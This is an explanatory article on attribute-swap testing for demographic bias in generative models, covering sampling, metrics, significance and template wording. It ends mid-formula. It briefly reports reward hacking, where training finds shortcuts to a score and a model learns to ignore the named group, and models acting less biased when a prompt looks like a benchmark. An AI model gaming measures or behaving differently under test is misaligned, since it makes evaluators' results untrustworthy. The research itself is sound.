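# Attribute-swap tests: checking whether generative models treat demographic groups consistently

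## What an attribute-swap test is

An attribute-swap test checks whether a generative model, a system that produces images or text on request, treats demographic groups consistently. The tester writes prompts that are identical except for one demographic term, runs each prompt many times and compares the outputs. For an image generator, a swapped set might consist of "a photo of a woman surgeon", "a photo of a man surgeon", "a photo of a Black surgeon" and "a photo of a White surgeon". The tester compares outputs within one attribute, woman with man and Black with White, because comparing the woman surgeon with the Black surgeon would mix gender with race.

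The outputs can differ in quality, as when one group's images have more blurred faces or malformed hands, or in detail, as when one surgeon stands in a working operating theatre and the other in front of a grey backdrop. The system may refuse one request and fulfil the other. An image may also include stereotyped content the prompt didn't ask for, such as a run-down clinic behind the Black surgeon. The between-group gap is the difference between groups in one of these outcomes, expressed as a number. If a system refused 9 of 100 requests for a Black surgeon and 2 of 100 for a White one, the gap in refusals would be 7 percentage points.

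Generators sample at random, so one pair of pictures proves very little. A test needs many images per prompt, and the total grows quickly. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which looks for demographic bias in pictures of objects, used a base prompt for each object and nine variants, one for each of three ages, two genders and four ethnicities. With eight objects, five generators and 20 images per prompt, that came to 8,000 images. The base prompt names no demographic group, so it provides the neutral reference point this field needs.

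### The parts of an image generator

A prompt typed into a commercial product passes through several systems, and any of them can introduce a difference in how demographic groups are treated. OpenAI's products are a convenient example because the company has publicly described their parts and they are widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts their use at 4 billion images a week.

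The prompt often goes first to a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or alters the text before the image generator receives it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes ChatGPT turning vague requests into detailed ones and adding descriptions of gender and race where the user had given none. The newer "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) goes further, using reasoning and live web search to develop a basic prompt into a finished image. A gap between groups can therefore appear before any image is generated. If the rewriter adds a named procedure and dramatic lighting to the man's prompt but only a white coat to the woman's, the man's image will be richer even if the generator treats both groups the same.

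Safety filters work at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks requests against policy before they reach the generator, and a monitor that checks both the input text and images and the output image. Any of these checks can cause a refusal, for different reasons. Blocking the words "Black surgeon" would be a fault in how the filter handles text, whereas blocking the finished picture might come from something the generator drew.

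*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, divides the generator itself into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and if it places "doctor" close to male terms, the output is skewed from the start. The main network learns the distribution of its training images and, according to the survey, often exaggerates it by settling on the most probable kind of person. The third part is a compression step, which many generators use to save computation. It keeps the features that dominate the training data, so it may discard particular skin tones or facial structures, which the decoder cannot restore. This loss matters especially for a swap test because naming the group in the prompt does not repair it.

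Finally, a system can generate several candidate images and choose among them with a quality scorer, a model that assigns each image a number for quality, appeal or match to the prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* images for one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If the prompt is "a photo of a Black surgeon", all the candidates should show Black surgeons, so a scorer that lowers all their scores by the same amount still picks the same image. But if the scorer ranks images of one group well and images of another group badly, the second group gets a worse pick. If the prompt doesn't specify a group, lowering one group's scores by the same amount does matter, because the candidates may show different groups and the scorer helps decide who appears.

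A tester who uses the finished product sees only the combined effect of all this. Running the same swapped set through another route can help locate the cause. In 2023, OpenAI's outside testers could reach DALL·E 3 through both the ChatGPT interface and direct programming access, and OpenAI warned that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. If a gap appears through only one route, the cause is probably something other than the generator they share.

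### How a swap test differs from a diversity score

A swap test measures how an image generator treats each demographic group when the prompt names it. Most published figures on demographic bias in these systems measure something else. An aggregate diversity score, for example, is a single number for how evenly groups appear across outputs, usually from prompts that name no group.

The common version uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Let $K$ be the number of groups and $p_g$ the share of images that show group $g$. The score is

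$$D = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} p_g \log p_g ,$$

where a group with no images contributes zero. Dividing by $\log K$ puts the result between 0, when every image shows the same group, and 1, when all groups have equal shares. Suppose 20 images from "a photo of a surgeon" show 15 men and 5 women. In base 2 the sum is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81, and since $\log_2 2$ is 1, that is also the score. Nineteen men and one woman would give 0.29. So the number is fairly forgiving: a three-to-one imbalance still scores above 0.8. It is also blind to direction, as 15 women and 5 men would score exactly the same.

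*A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) applies this formula separately to gender, ethnicity and age, then averages the results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) computes the entropy for prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and also reports the share of prompts for which 20 repetitions produce more than one value of the attribute. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead applies the formula to the faces within a single picture, so a generator could get a perfect score while drawing the same mixed group every time.

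The meaning of a high score depends on how it is calculated. A generator that draws only men for "surgeon" and only women for "nurse" scores 0 if each prompt is scored separately, but 1 if the images are pooled. The choice of prompts also matters. In 2023 OpenAI described DALL·E 3's default people as disproportionately white, young and female, but in 2025 it reported that the same model drew men in 86% of its images of individuals. Much of this difference is probably because the first description drew partly on what early users had asked for, while the second was based on a fixed set of under-specified prompts.

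A score of 1 also does not show how much the images within each group vary. Ten near-identical images of women and ten near-identical images of men would score 1. For this reason, *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the formula for general categories, adds a second entropy over individual instances.

The two kinds of measurement reflect different ideas of fairness. Smith and colleagues sort the literature into three: demographic parity, which aims for equal shares whatever the real world looks like; proportional representation, which aims for shares that match an outside baseline such as workforce statistics; and performance parity, which requires the model to do its job equally well for every group. The entropy score is based on demographic parity, because it reaches 1 only when shares are equal. A swap test on quality or detail checks for performance parity.

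Neither result implies the other. A generator could draw men and women equally often for "surgeon" but make worse pictures of women when a user asks for one, or it could draw only men by default but produce equally good images of both when asked. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI responded to skewed defaults by tuning the instructions ChatGPT used to rewrite prompts. Its demographic evaluation checked whether the rewriter added gender and race to the right prompts and in what proportions. A change like this can raise a diversity score without changing the image generator. When the user has already typed "a woman surgeon", the rewriter has no gender to add, so a swapped set can reveal unequal treatment that the fix for neutral prompts doesn't address.

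### From causal fairness to word swaps

The reasoning behind attribute-swap tests is older than generative models. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues, who gave university faculty identical résumés for a lab-manager post under the name "John" or "Jennifer". Faculty were significantly more likely to favour John. Because only the name differed, it had to be the cause.

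Kusner and colleagues formalised this idea for machine learning in 2017 as counterfactual fairness. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), Huang, Zhang and colleagues summarise the criterion as requiring a model to make the same prediction before and after an intervention on the sensitive attribute in a causal graph. The graph is a diagram of what influences what in the process that produced the data. Changing an applicant's sex in it also changes everything that sex has influenced, perhaps a gap in employment, and leaves the rest fixed. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) states the same condition for a counterfactual image, in which the attribute changes but every other attribute it does not cause stays the same.

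That definition is demanding because somebody has to decide what race or sex does and does not cause. Lohia (2022) notes in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* that social scientists have objected to the whole concept. In 2019, Garg and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by limiting the graph to the model itself, with words as input and the model's response as output. Huang and colleagues adopt the same approach. Intervening on the attribute then means replacing a word, which doesn't require a model of society.

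An attribute-swap test of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts under labels, changes an attribute in a text and checks whether the label changes. In one of Lohia's examples, "Who would read a book by a woman" becomes "Who would read a book by a man". The flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one swapped version gets a different label. The swap leaves other details unchanged, even when they depend on the attribute. If "Christ" becomes "Vishnu" in a sentence about a magnificent statue in a church, the statue stays in the church, and the classifier may be reacting to an odd sentence.

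Generated text needs one more step, because a model that writes something new each time has no single label to flip. Huang and colleagues therefore compare distributions. Their swapped input $\tilde{x}$ is the original $x$ with every word tied to one group replaced by its counterpart for another group and all other words left alone. They sample many continuations of each, have a sentiment classifier score every continuation from 0 to 1, and measure

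$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\big|\,p(S(x)>\tau) - p(S(\tilde{x})>\tau)\,\big| ,$$

where $S$ is the sentiment score and $\tau$ a cut-off drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This quantity, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the average difference in the share of continuations above the cut-off. The model passes if the distance stays below a chosen threshold. In their opening illustration, which swaps occupations, they had the language model GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant. The distance was 0.13, so the share of continuations above a random cut-off differed by 13 percentage points on average, with the more positive text going to the baker.

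Shukla's TIBET, a framework for finding bias in image generators, applies the method to images. It makes counterfactual versions of a prompt, generates images from each and compares them. This comparison is less controlled than in a text classifier, where the rest of the sentence stays the same. An image generator draws a whole new picture, so the pose, the light and the surgeon's apparent age may all change along with the demographic term. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which compares scores for matched images, acknowledges that perfectly controlled demographic counterfactuals do not exist. Editing one photograph, as in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, comes closer, but human annotators still had to check that the edit had changed the sex and preserved everything else. An attribute-swap test controls only the prompt, and even that imperfectly,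 because some groups are usually named explicitly (marked) while others are assumed when no group is named (unmarked).

### Why a target invites gaming

A system games a measure when it scores well without having the property the measure is meant to track. Researchers call this reward hacking when it results from training. It can happen without anyone intending it.

The cause is how training works. A quality scorer used in training is called a reward model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* describes the usual procedure: training adjusts the generator so that its images receive a higher expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The procedure uses only the score, which does no harm as long as the only way to raise it is to make a better image. If there is a shortcut to a higher score, training reinforces it just as readily, and stronger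 optimisation is more likely to find one. Training can also optimise parts other than the generator. *APE* (2026) trains a prompt rewriter on rewards computed from the final images while the generator stays frozen, so any shortcut would have to appear in the wording of the prompts.

Huang and colleagues ran into a fairness version of the problem when they tried to shrink the gap in sentiment by training their language model to have similar internal representations for an input and its swapped counterpart. They found that pushing too hard for similarity can teach the model to ignore the demographic word altogether. Such a model is "completely fair" by the measure, but it no longer writes about the person in the prompt. Their second method compares only the features related to sentiment, though its success depends on how good the sentiment classifier is. An image generator would fail in the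 same way as the first method if it returned the same surgeon whichever group the user named.

It is sometimes unclear whether a diversity score has been gamed. A rewriter that adds a random gender and ethnicity to every neutral prompt can push the score close to 1. Someone who cares only about who appears in the images would call that a success, but Smith and colleagues call this kind of fix a superficial patch because the associations inside the generator remain. A between-group gap can be closed by producing better images for the worse-served group, but also by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. For example, a system that refused every prompt in the swapped set would have no gap in refusals.

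## Building the prompts and comparing the outputs

A swap test starts with a prompt template that has a blank for the demographic term, such as "a photo of a ___ surgeon". The tester fills the blank with each term on a list of groups to produce the set of prompts. The tester must also decide how many outputs to sample per prompt, which outcomes to measure and how to tell a real gap from chance.

### The template and the list of groups

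A template can have more than one blank. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) built captions from an opening phrase, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". It used six races, two genders and five physical characteristics, and pairing attributes of different kinds gave 52 combinations. With four opening phrases and 260 occupations, this produced 54,080 captions. Using two blanks lets a tester find a gap that affects Middle Eastern women but not Middle Eastern men or women in general. But on the same budget, the tester can generate fewer images per prompt.

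The choice of groups affects the result. Huang and colleagues compared text about ten countries, which they chose by running their model on a longer list and keeping those for which it tended to produce the most positive or negative text. That's a sensible way to find out whether a bias exists, but the average gap among those ten almost certainly exceeds the average gap among countries in general.

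A name used to fill the blank may have associations of its own. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group so that the effect of a single name isn't mistaken for a group effect. The position of the term also matters. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial language models and found more bias when the demographic information was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than in the user's message. A tester should therefore put the term where real users or operators would put it, and keep it there for every group.

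### Repeated samples and the noise floor

A tester can't distinguish bias from random variation with only one output per prompt. Suppose a system refuses one request in ten at random, whoever the request is about. If a tester sends one request for a Black surgeon and one for a White surgeon, the system will refuse exactly one of them 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though it treats the two groups identically.

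In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured run-to-run variation in a clinical agent, a language model that works through a patient's case in several steps. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical text and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

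Changing the sampling settings can reduce disagreement between repeated runs, but not reliably. At temperature 0, where a model is supposed to pick its most probable next word every time, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machines gave consistent answers across runs, but a model hosted by an outside provider did not. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's disagreement. The noise floor is therefore specific to a model and its settings, and a tester who changes either has to measure it again.

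For an image generator, the tester can make two batches from the same prompt, treat them as two groups and compute the gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses this idea to study whether methods for speeding up language models make their answers worse. The expected difference in score between two samples from the unmodified model is exactly zero, even if the judge is biased, because the samples are interchangeable. Over 220 prompts, the observed difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The spread of these differences also shows how many prompts a study needs. A single pair of batches gives only one measurement of the noise, so it is better to split a large batch at random many times and see how large the gap usually gets.

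A common way to report a swap test is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the outcome changes when the demographic term does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this is a surprisingly weak measure. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p_a$ for one group and $p_b$ for the other, the expected flip rate from one output each is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p_a(1-p_a) + 2p_b(1-p_b)\big] + (p_b-p_a)^2 .$$

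The first term is the average of the two groups' noise floors, and the real effect adds only the square of the difference in refusal rates. If a system refuses 10% of requests for one group and 17% for the other, the floors are 18.0% and 28.2%, which average 23.1%. The expected flip rate is 23.6%, so a gap of 7 percentage points raises it by only half a point. A tester who measured the floor on the second group alone would find a flip rate below the floor, despite a real difference in treatment.

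If the system treats both groups alike, a pair with different outcomes is equally likely to differ in either direction. McNemar's test checks whether one direction is more common than the other. It needs only one output per group for each case, provided there are many independent cases. It can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases, because they cancel out.

### What a fixed seed holds constant

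A diffusion model, a widely used type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt at each step. The computer generates this noise from a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt, settings and software, the model normally produces the same image. If only the demographic term changes, the starting noise stays the same, but the guidance differs at every step. The two images may share a rough layout, but as Howard and colleagues point out, details such as the background can change.

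The same thing happens in text. With a fixed seed, Huang and colleagues' language model continued a sentence about an accountant and one about a designer with the same three words, "are an ordinary", but the rest of each continuation was different.

Pairing images by seed can still reduce the number of images a tester needs. If both images in a pair tend to be good or bad together, the difference between them is less noisy than the difference between two unrelated images. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, the variance of the difference halves, and so does the number of images needed. Pairing saves nothing if the scores are uncorrelated. Each seed is only one draw whether or not the scores are correlated, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* still reports a noise floor even though it pairs every comparison on the seed.

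Prompt-to-Prompt, a method by Hertz and colleagues, keeps the images more similar. The generator's cross-attention maps link each word of the prompt to regions of the picture. The method reuses the maps from one image while generating another, so the surgeon and the operating table tend to stay in the same places when the demographic term changes. Sharing the maps for more of the generation steps makes the images more alike but can block changes that need a different shape.

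Howard and colleagues extended this method to produce a whole swapped set at once. Because the right amount of sharing varies, they drew it at random each time and generated 100 candidates per caption, about 5.4 million images in total. They then filtered the candidates, mainly with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept 170,832 images. In a sample they checked by hand, the last filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

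They built this dataset to test vision-language models, which match pictures with text, so discarding bad pictures made sense. In a test of the generator itself, the bad pictures are part of the result, and filtering them out would hide differences in how often the generator fails for each group. In an earlier paper by the same team, Howard, Madasu and colleagues' *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), the generator failed to draw a woman in 12 of 100 images when the prompt asked for a Middle Eastern woman, compared with 1 to 5 of 100 for the other five races. The difference between 12 and 5 could be chance, but the difference between 12 and 1 is hard to explain that way.

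Sharing attention maps raises a similar problem. If a generator tends to put the Black surgeon in a run-down clinic, reusing the layout from the White surgeon's picture may remove the difference the tester is looking for. The technique is useful for making matched pictures to test another system, such as a quality scorer. To find out what users get, the tester needs outputs generated without it, and enough of them for accidental differences to average out.

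### Putting a number on the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in means,

$$\Delta = \bar{x}_b - \bar{x}_a ,$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are the two groups' average scores. If $x$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, this is the difference in refusal rates. It's easy to understand and shows which group does worse, but it ignores everything except the average. Suppose every image of one group scores 0.5 for quality, while half of the other group's images score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The means are equal, though users in the second case get a bad picture half the time.

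The Wasserstein-1 distance, which Huang and colleagues use for sentiment, picks this up. It can be read as the average distance by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, here 0.3. Huang and colleagues combine these distances in two ways. Their individual version compares every pair of groups within each template and then takes the average:

$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{MK(K-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{a<b} W_1\big(P_a^m, P_b^m\big),$$

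where $M$ is the number of templates, $K$ the number of groups and $P_a^m$ the distribution of scores for group $a$ in template $m$. The group version first pools all of a group's outputs across templates, giving $P_a$, and compares the result with the distribution for everyone, $P_*$:

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K} W_1\big(P_a, P_*\big).$$

The group and individual versions can disagree. If a generator makes better pictures of women for "nurse" and better pictures of men for "surgeon", by the same amount, pooling may cancel the differences and bring the group version to zero, while the individual version would still show them. The two versions are also on different scales. With two groups of equal size, the group version is half the distance between the groups, because each group makes up half of the pool.

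Some outcomes are categories, such as the type of room behind the surgeon. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the shares in each category. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{A_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{A_k} .$$

The divergence runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the groups have no category in common. Its values can look misleadingly small. If 70% of one group's images and 50% of the other's show an operating theatre, and the rest show a plain backdrop, the divergence is only 0.03. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* also uses this measure.

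Neither distance can be negative, so noise tends to push both above zero. For Jensen-Shannon divergence with $K$ categories and $n$ images per batch, two batches from the same prompt differ by roughly $(K-1)/(4n\ln 2)$ on average. In the operating-theatre example, that is about 0.018 with 20 images per group and 0.0018 with 200. A divergence of 0.03 is therefore unremarkable with 20 images per group but well above the average noise with 200.

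All these formulas depend on how the outputs are scored. Huang and colleagues worried that their sentiment classifiers might be biased, so they used three, including one that only counts positive and negative words. It was less accurate, but the name of a country or an occupation couldn't affect its score. They also asked people to rate 50 continuations of a prompt about a designer and 50 of one about an accountant. The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 after training to reduce the bias. With 50 continuations per prompt, the remaining 0.056 could be mostly noise.

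### Testing whether the gap is real

Suppose an image generator refuses 20 of 200 requests for one group and 34 of 200 for another. The rates are 10% and 17%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. Dividing it by its standard error, the typical size of the random variation in such a gap, gives

$$z = \frac{0.17-0.10}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.10\times0.90}{200}+\dfrac{0.17\times0.83}{200}}} \approx \frac{0.07}{0.034} \approx 2.06 .$$

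If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3.9% of the time. That is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the gap counts as statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 13.7 percentage points, so the real gap could be trivial or very large.

If these were two of nine groups, such as nationalities, there would be 36 pairs to compare. With 36 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be 84%. The comparisons aren't fully independent because they share groups, but a tester who reports the biggest of 36 gaps will still usually have something to report. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The gap's p-value of 0.039 is far above that.

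The correction is strict, but a tester can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them in advance. The pain-management audit compares every other identity with a White male reference. With nine groups, that would leave eight comparisons and a cut-off of 0.00625, and the gap in the invented example would still not be statistically significant. It would be significant only if the tester had chosen this one pair before seeing the data.

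A non-significant result doesn't show that the groups receive equal treatment. With 200 requests per group and rates like these, the true gap must be at least about 9.5 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 7-point gap with the same probability would take about 370 requests per group, or about 770 with the correction for 36 pairs. The pain-management audit reports its minimum detectable effect alongside its estimates because readers can learn little from a finding of "no significant bias" without it.

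The distances need a different test because they have no simple standard error. A tester can pool the outputs of two groups, shuffle the group labels many times and see how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach to text. It samples repeatedly to measure how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same, then reports how far a changed prompt shifts them and whether the shift is significant.

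### When the template is reworded

All of this can establish a gap for one particular sentence, but not that the gap would remain if the sentence were reworded without changing its meaning.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They reworded existing templates by hand, changing "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]", for example, to "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". For sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias. One of these reversed the direction of the bias, while in the other 12 the result only gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen when the gap barely changes.

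Their results for filling in a missing word are harder to dismiss. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised this share to 67%, while "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

Newer language models are still sensitive to wording, though the direction of a bias seems more stable than its size. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a bias test for question answering, found that GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, always in the same direction. The ranking of models was less stable. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least biased of three models to the most biased, although a change in the software that ran it may have contributed. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which asks models to rate the people of different places, one model consistently gave lower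 intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.90 across the original template and four rewordings.

Some of the apparent effect of wording is noise. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), asking the same question in three different wordings changed the model's choice for 10.5% of items on average, while asking it three times in identical words changed the choice for 6.3%. The second figure comes from a smaller set of items, but it suggests that more than half of the instability would have appeared without rewording.

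Rewording can also serve as the baseline for a swap. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. They also used this kind of baseline to re-examine an earlier study of medical decisions, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

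The earlier findings of bias may not all be noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula shows that a real effect can add very little to a flip rate, so two similar flip rates are weak evidence of equal treatment. Yang and colleagues themselves found clear gender bias in a task that matched biographies to occupations, using a method that tracked direction. They also found that measures based on the model's answer probabilities, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, detected effects far better than flip rates did. Possible baselines include paraphrasing the prompt and adding a harmless placebo word.

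Wording can also reveal that a prompt is a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that language models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to testing. A model may therefore appear less biased when a template looks like a bias benchmark than when an ordinary user makes the same request.

The practical answer is to use many templates and report how much the gap varies among them. Images from one template tend to share its quirks, so twenty images from each of ten templates are not quite equivalent to 200 independent images. It is safer to compute the gap for each template and test whether the ten gaps differ from zero on average. The workload grows quickly as templates are added. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) created 54 versions of every prompt and had to limit that part of the study to three models.

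All of these measurements come from text models. Image generators have a text encoder and often a prompt rewriter, so they are very likely somewhat sensitive to wording too, but the size of the effect may differ.

### Generating prompt pairs automatically

Writing dozens of templates by hand is slow, and the results tend to resemble one another. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model rewrite real internet comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model could change several words consistently. In one comment, it replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man", changes that a simple word list would probably miss. But this rewrite also changes the gender, so the comparison doesn't isolate religion. Fryer and colleagues used automatic filters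 and human raters to remove bad rewrites.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that generates both prompts in each pair. It starts from 1,508 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in an existing dataset and reduces each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. The tester chooses an intent, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation. GPT-4o mini then writes varied pairs of prompts that fit the intent and differ only in the group. One pair consists of a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and the same question about straight men.

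The researchers wrote pairs until three in a row added almost no new vocabulary. Twelve pairs were enough for most topics. With four intents, that made 72,384 pairs.

CAFFE's method of comparing the answers is much less convincing. It computes how similar the two answers are in meaning and counts the pair as a failure if the similarity is below 0.9. With latent semantic analysis as the similarity measure, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of a sample of 10,858 pairs, and Llama-2 failed 93%. With a measure based on the language model BERT, failure rates for the same kind of test were below 10%. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures, but a measure that flags more differences isn't necessarily better at finding unfair ones.

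CAFFE's main evaluation also used only one answer per prompt from each model, 325,728 in total, and did not compare these with repeated answers to the same prompt. Two answers to an identical question about gay men might well score below 0.9 too. A tester could keep CAFFE's method of writing prompts but use fewer prompts and ask each one more than once.

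## What else changes when a demographic word is added

Even with enough samples and varied templates, a swap test can mislead because adding a demographic word changes more than the group being described. Changing "a surgeon" to "a Black surgeon" in an image prompt specifies whom to draw, but it also mentions race where the original prompt didn't. Either difference could change the picture.

### Marked and unmarked groups

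The idea of markedness comes from the study of speech sounds. If two vowels differ only in length, the long one has an extra feature, called the mark. *The Sense of Grammar* recounts that the linguist Roman Jakobson took this distinction from his colleague Nikolai Trubetzkoy and in 1932 extended it to grammar and vocabulary. For example, the final "s" marks "surgeons" for number, while "surgeon" is unmarked. According to Bybee, Jakobson came to see this kind of asymmetry throughout language and culture.

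*Marked and unmarked* (Waugh, 1982) describes two interpretations of an unmarked term. The zero-interpretation leaves the feature open, and the minus-interpretation implies that it is absent. For example, "lion" can mean any lion, but in "a lion and a lioness" it means a male. A neutral prompt is ambiguous in the same way. A user who types "a surgeon" may mean any surgeon, but the generator may draw a White man nearly every time, as though the prompt had asked for one.

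*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) credits Waugh with applying markedness to gender and race. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts usually leave a White person's race unmentioned but often label everyone else's. *Masculine Defaults* (Cheryan and Markus, 2020) extends the idea beyond wording to organisations that treat characteristics associated with men as "standard, normal, neutral, or necessary". For instance, the computer science department at Harvey Mudd College used to favour students who could already program. This seemingly neutral preference gave men an advantage, because they are more likely than women to have taken programming classes at school.

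In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured racial defaults in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They compared the score for "a photo of a person" with the score for a label that named the person's race or ethnicity. The "person" label scored higher for 47.9% of White individuals and for 5.0% or less of every other group.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the measurement on three sets of faces. FairFace and UTKFace contain real photographs. The third set, which they call CausalFace, contains 18,000 artificial faces whose race, gender, age, expression, lighting and pose vary independently, so a difference between groups can't come from one group smiling more. For $N$ faces from one group, the measure is

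$$M = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(i,t_n) > \cos(i,t_m)\big] ,$$

where $t_n$ is the neutral text, $t_m$ is the text that names the group, and the cosine is CLIP's score for how well each text matches face $i$. It gives the percentage of faces that "person" fits better than, say, "white person".

| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15 | 54.12 | 32.58 |
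| Black | 1.00 | 3.92 | 2.89 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Men | 2.90 | 0.00 | 20.84 |
| Women | 6.63 | 0.00 | 11.59 |

The racial difference is large in all three datasets. But White faces are unmarked only in comparison with other faces, since "White person" was still the better match for about half of them in two datasets and for two-thirds in UTKFace. The measure shows no consistent default for gender, since men score higher than women in one dataset, lower in another and the same in the third. These figures come from one version of CLIP, and matching texts to faces is a different task from generating faces.

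*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) reports a different result for gender in a small text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A person prepared a meal", the model put the probability that "He prepared a meal" follows at 93%, compared with 24% for "She prepared a meal". Neither sentence follows, so the model was wrong mainly about men. A tester therefore can't assume that a group treated as the default by one model or in one task will be the default in another.

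Image generators have defaults too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan, in which Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" were most similar to its images of light-skinned Western men. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* found a default even in pictures of objects, where neutral prompts gave results resembling those for middle-aged and White people.

### Separating the group from the mention

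Comparing "a surgeon" with "a Black surgeon" therefore mixes the effect of the surgeon's race with the effect of mentioning race at all. Caption writers probably mention a surgeon's race mostly when it matters to the story, as in an article about the first Black surgeon at a hospital. The picture for that article is likely to be a posed portrait. A generator trained on such captions might draw more portraits for "a Black surgeon" and more operations for "a surgeon", even if it has learned nothing else about Black surgeons.

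Comparing "a Black surgeon" with "a White surgeon" is better, because both prompts mention race. But if American writers rarely mention that someone is White, "a White surgeon" is an unusual caption. The phrase may appear mostly in texts about race. The generator could also apply "white" to the surgeon's coat.

A three-way design tries to measure the effect of the mention. The tester runs a neutral prompt, a prompt for each group, and a prompt with a placebo modifier, a word that describes the person but should make no difference to the outcome, such as "a left-handed surgeon". Let $\bar{x}_0$, $\bar{x}_g$ and $\bar{x}_p$ be the average scores for the neutral prompt, group $g$ and the placebo. The change from naming a group has two parts,

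$$\bar{x}_g - \bar{x}_0 = m_g + e_g ,$$

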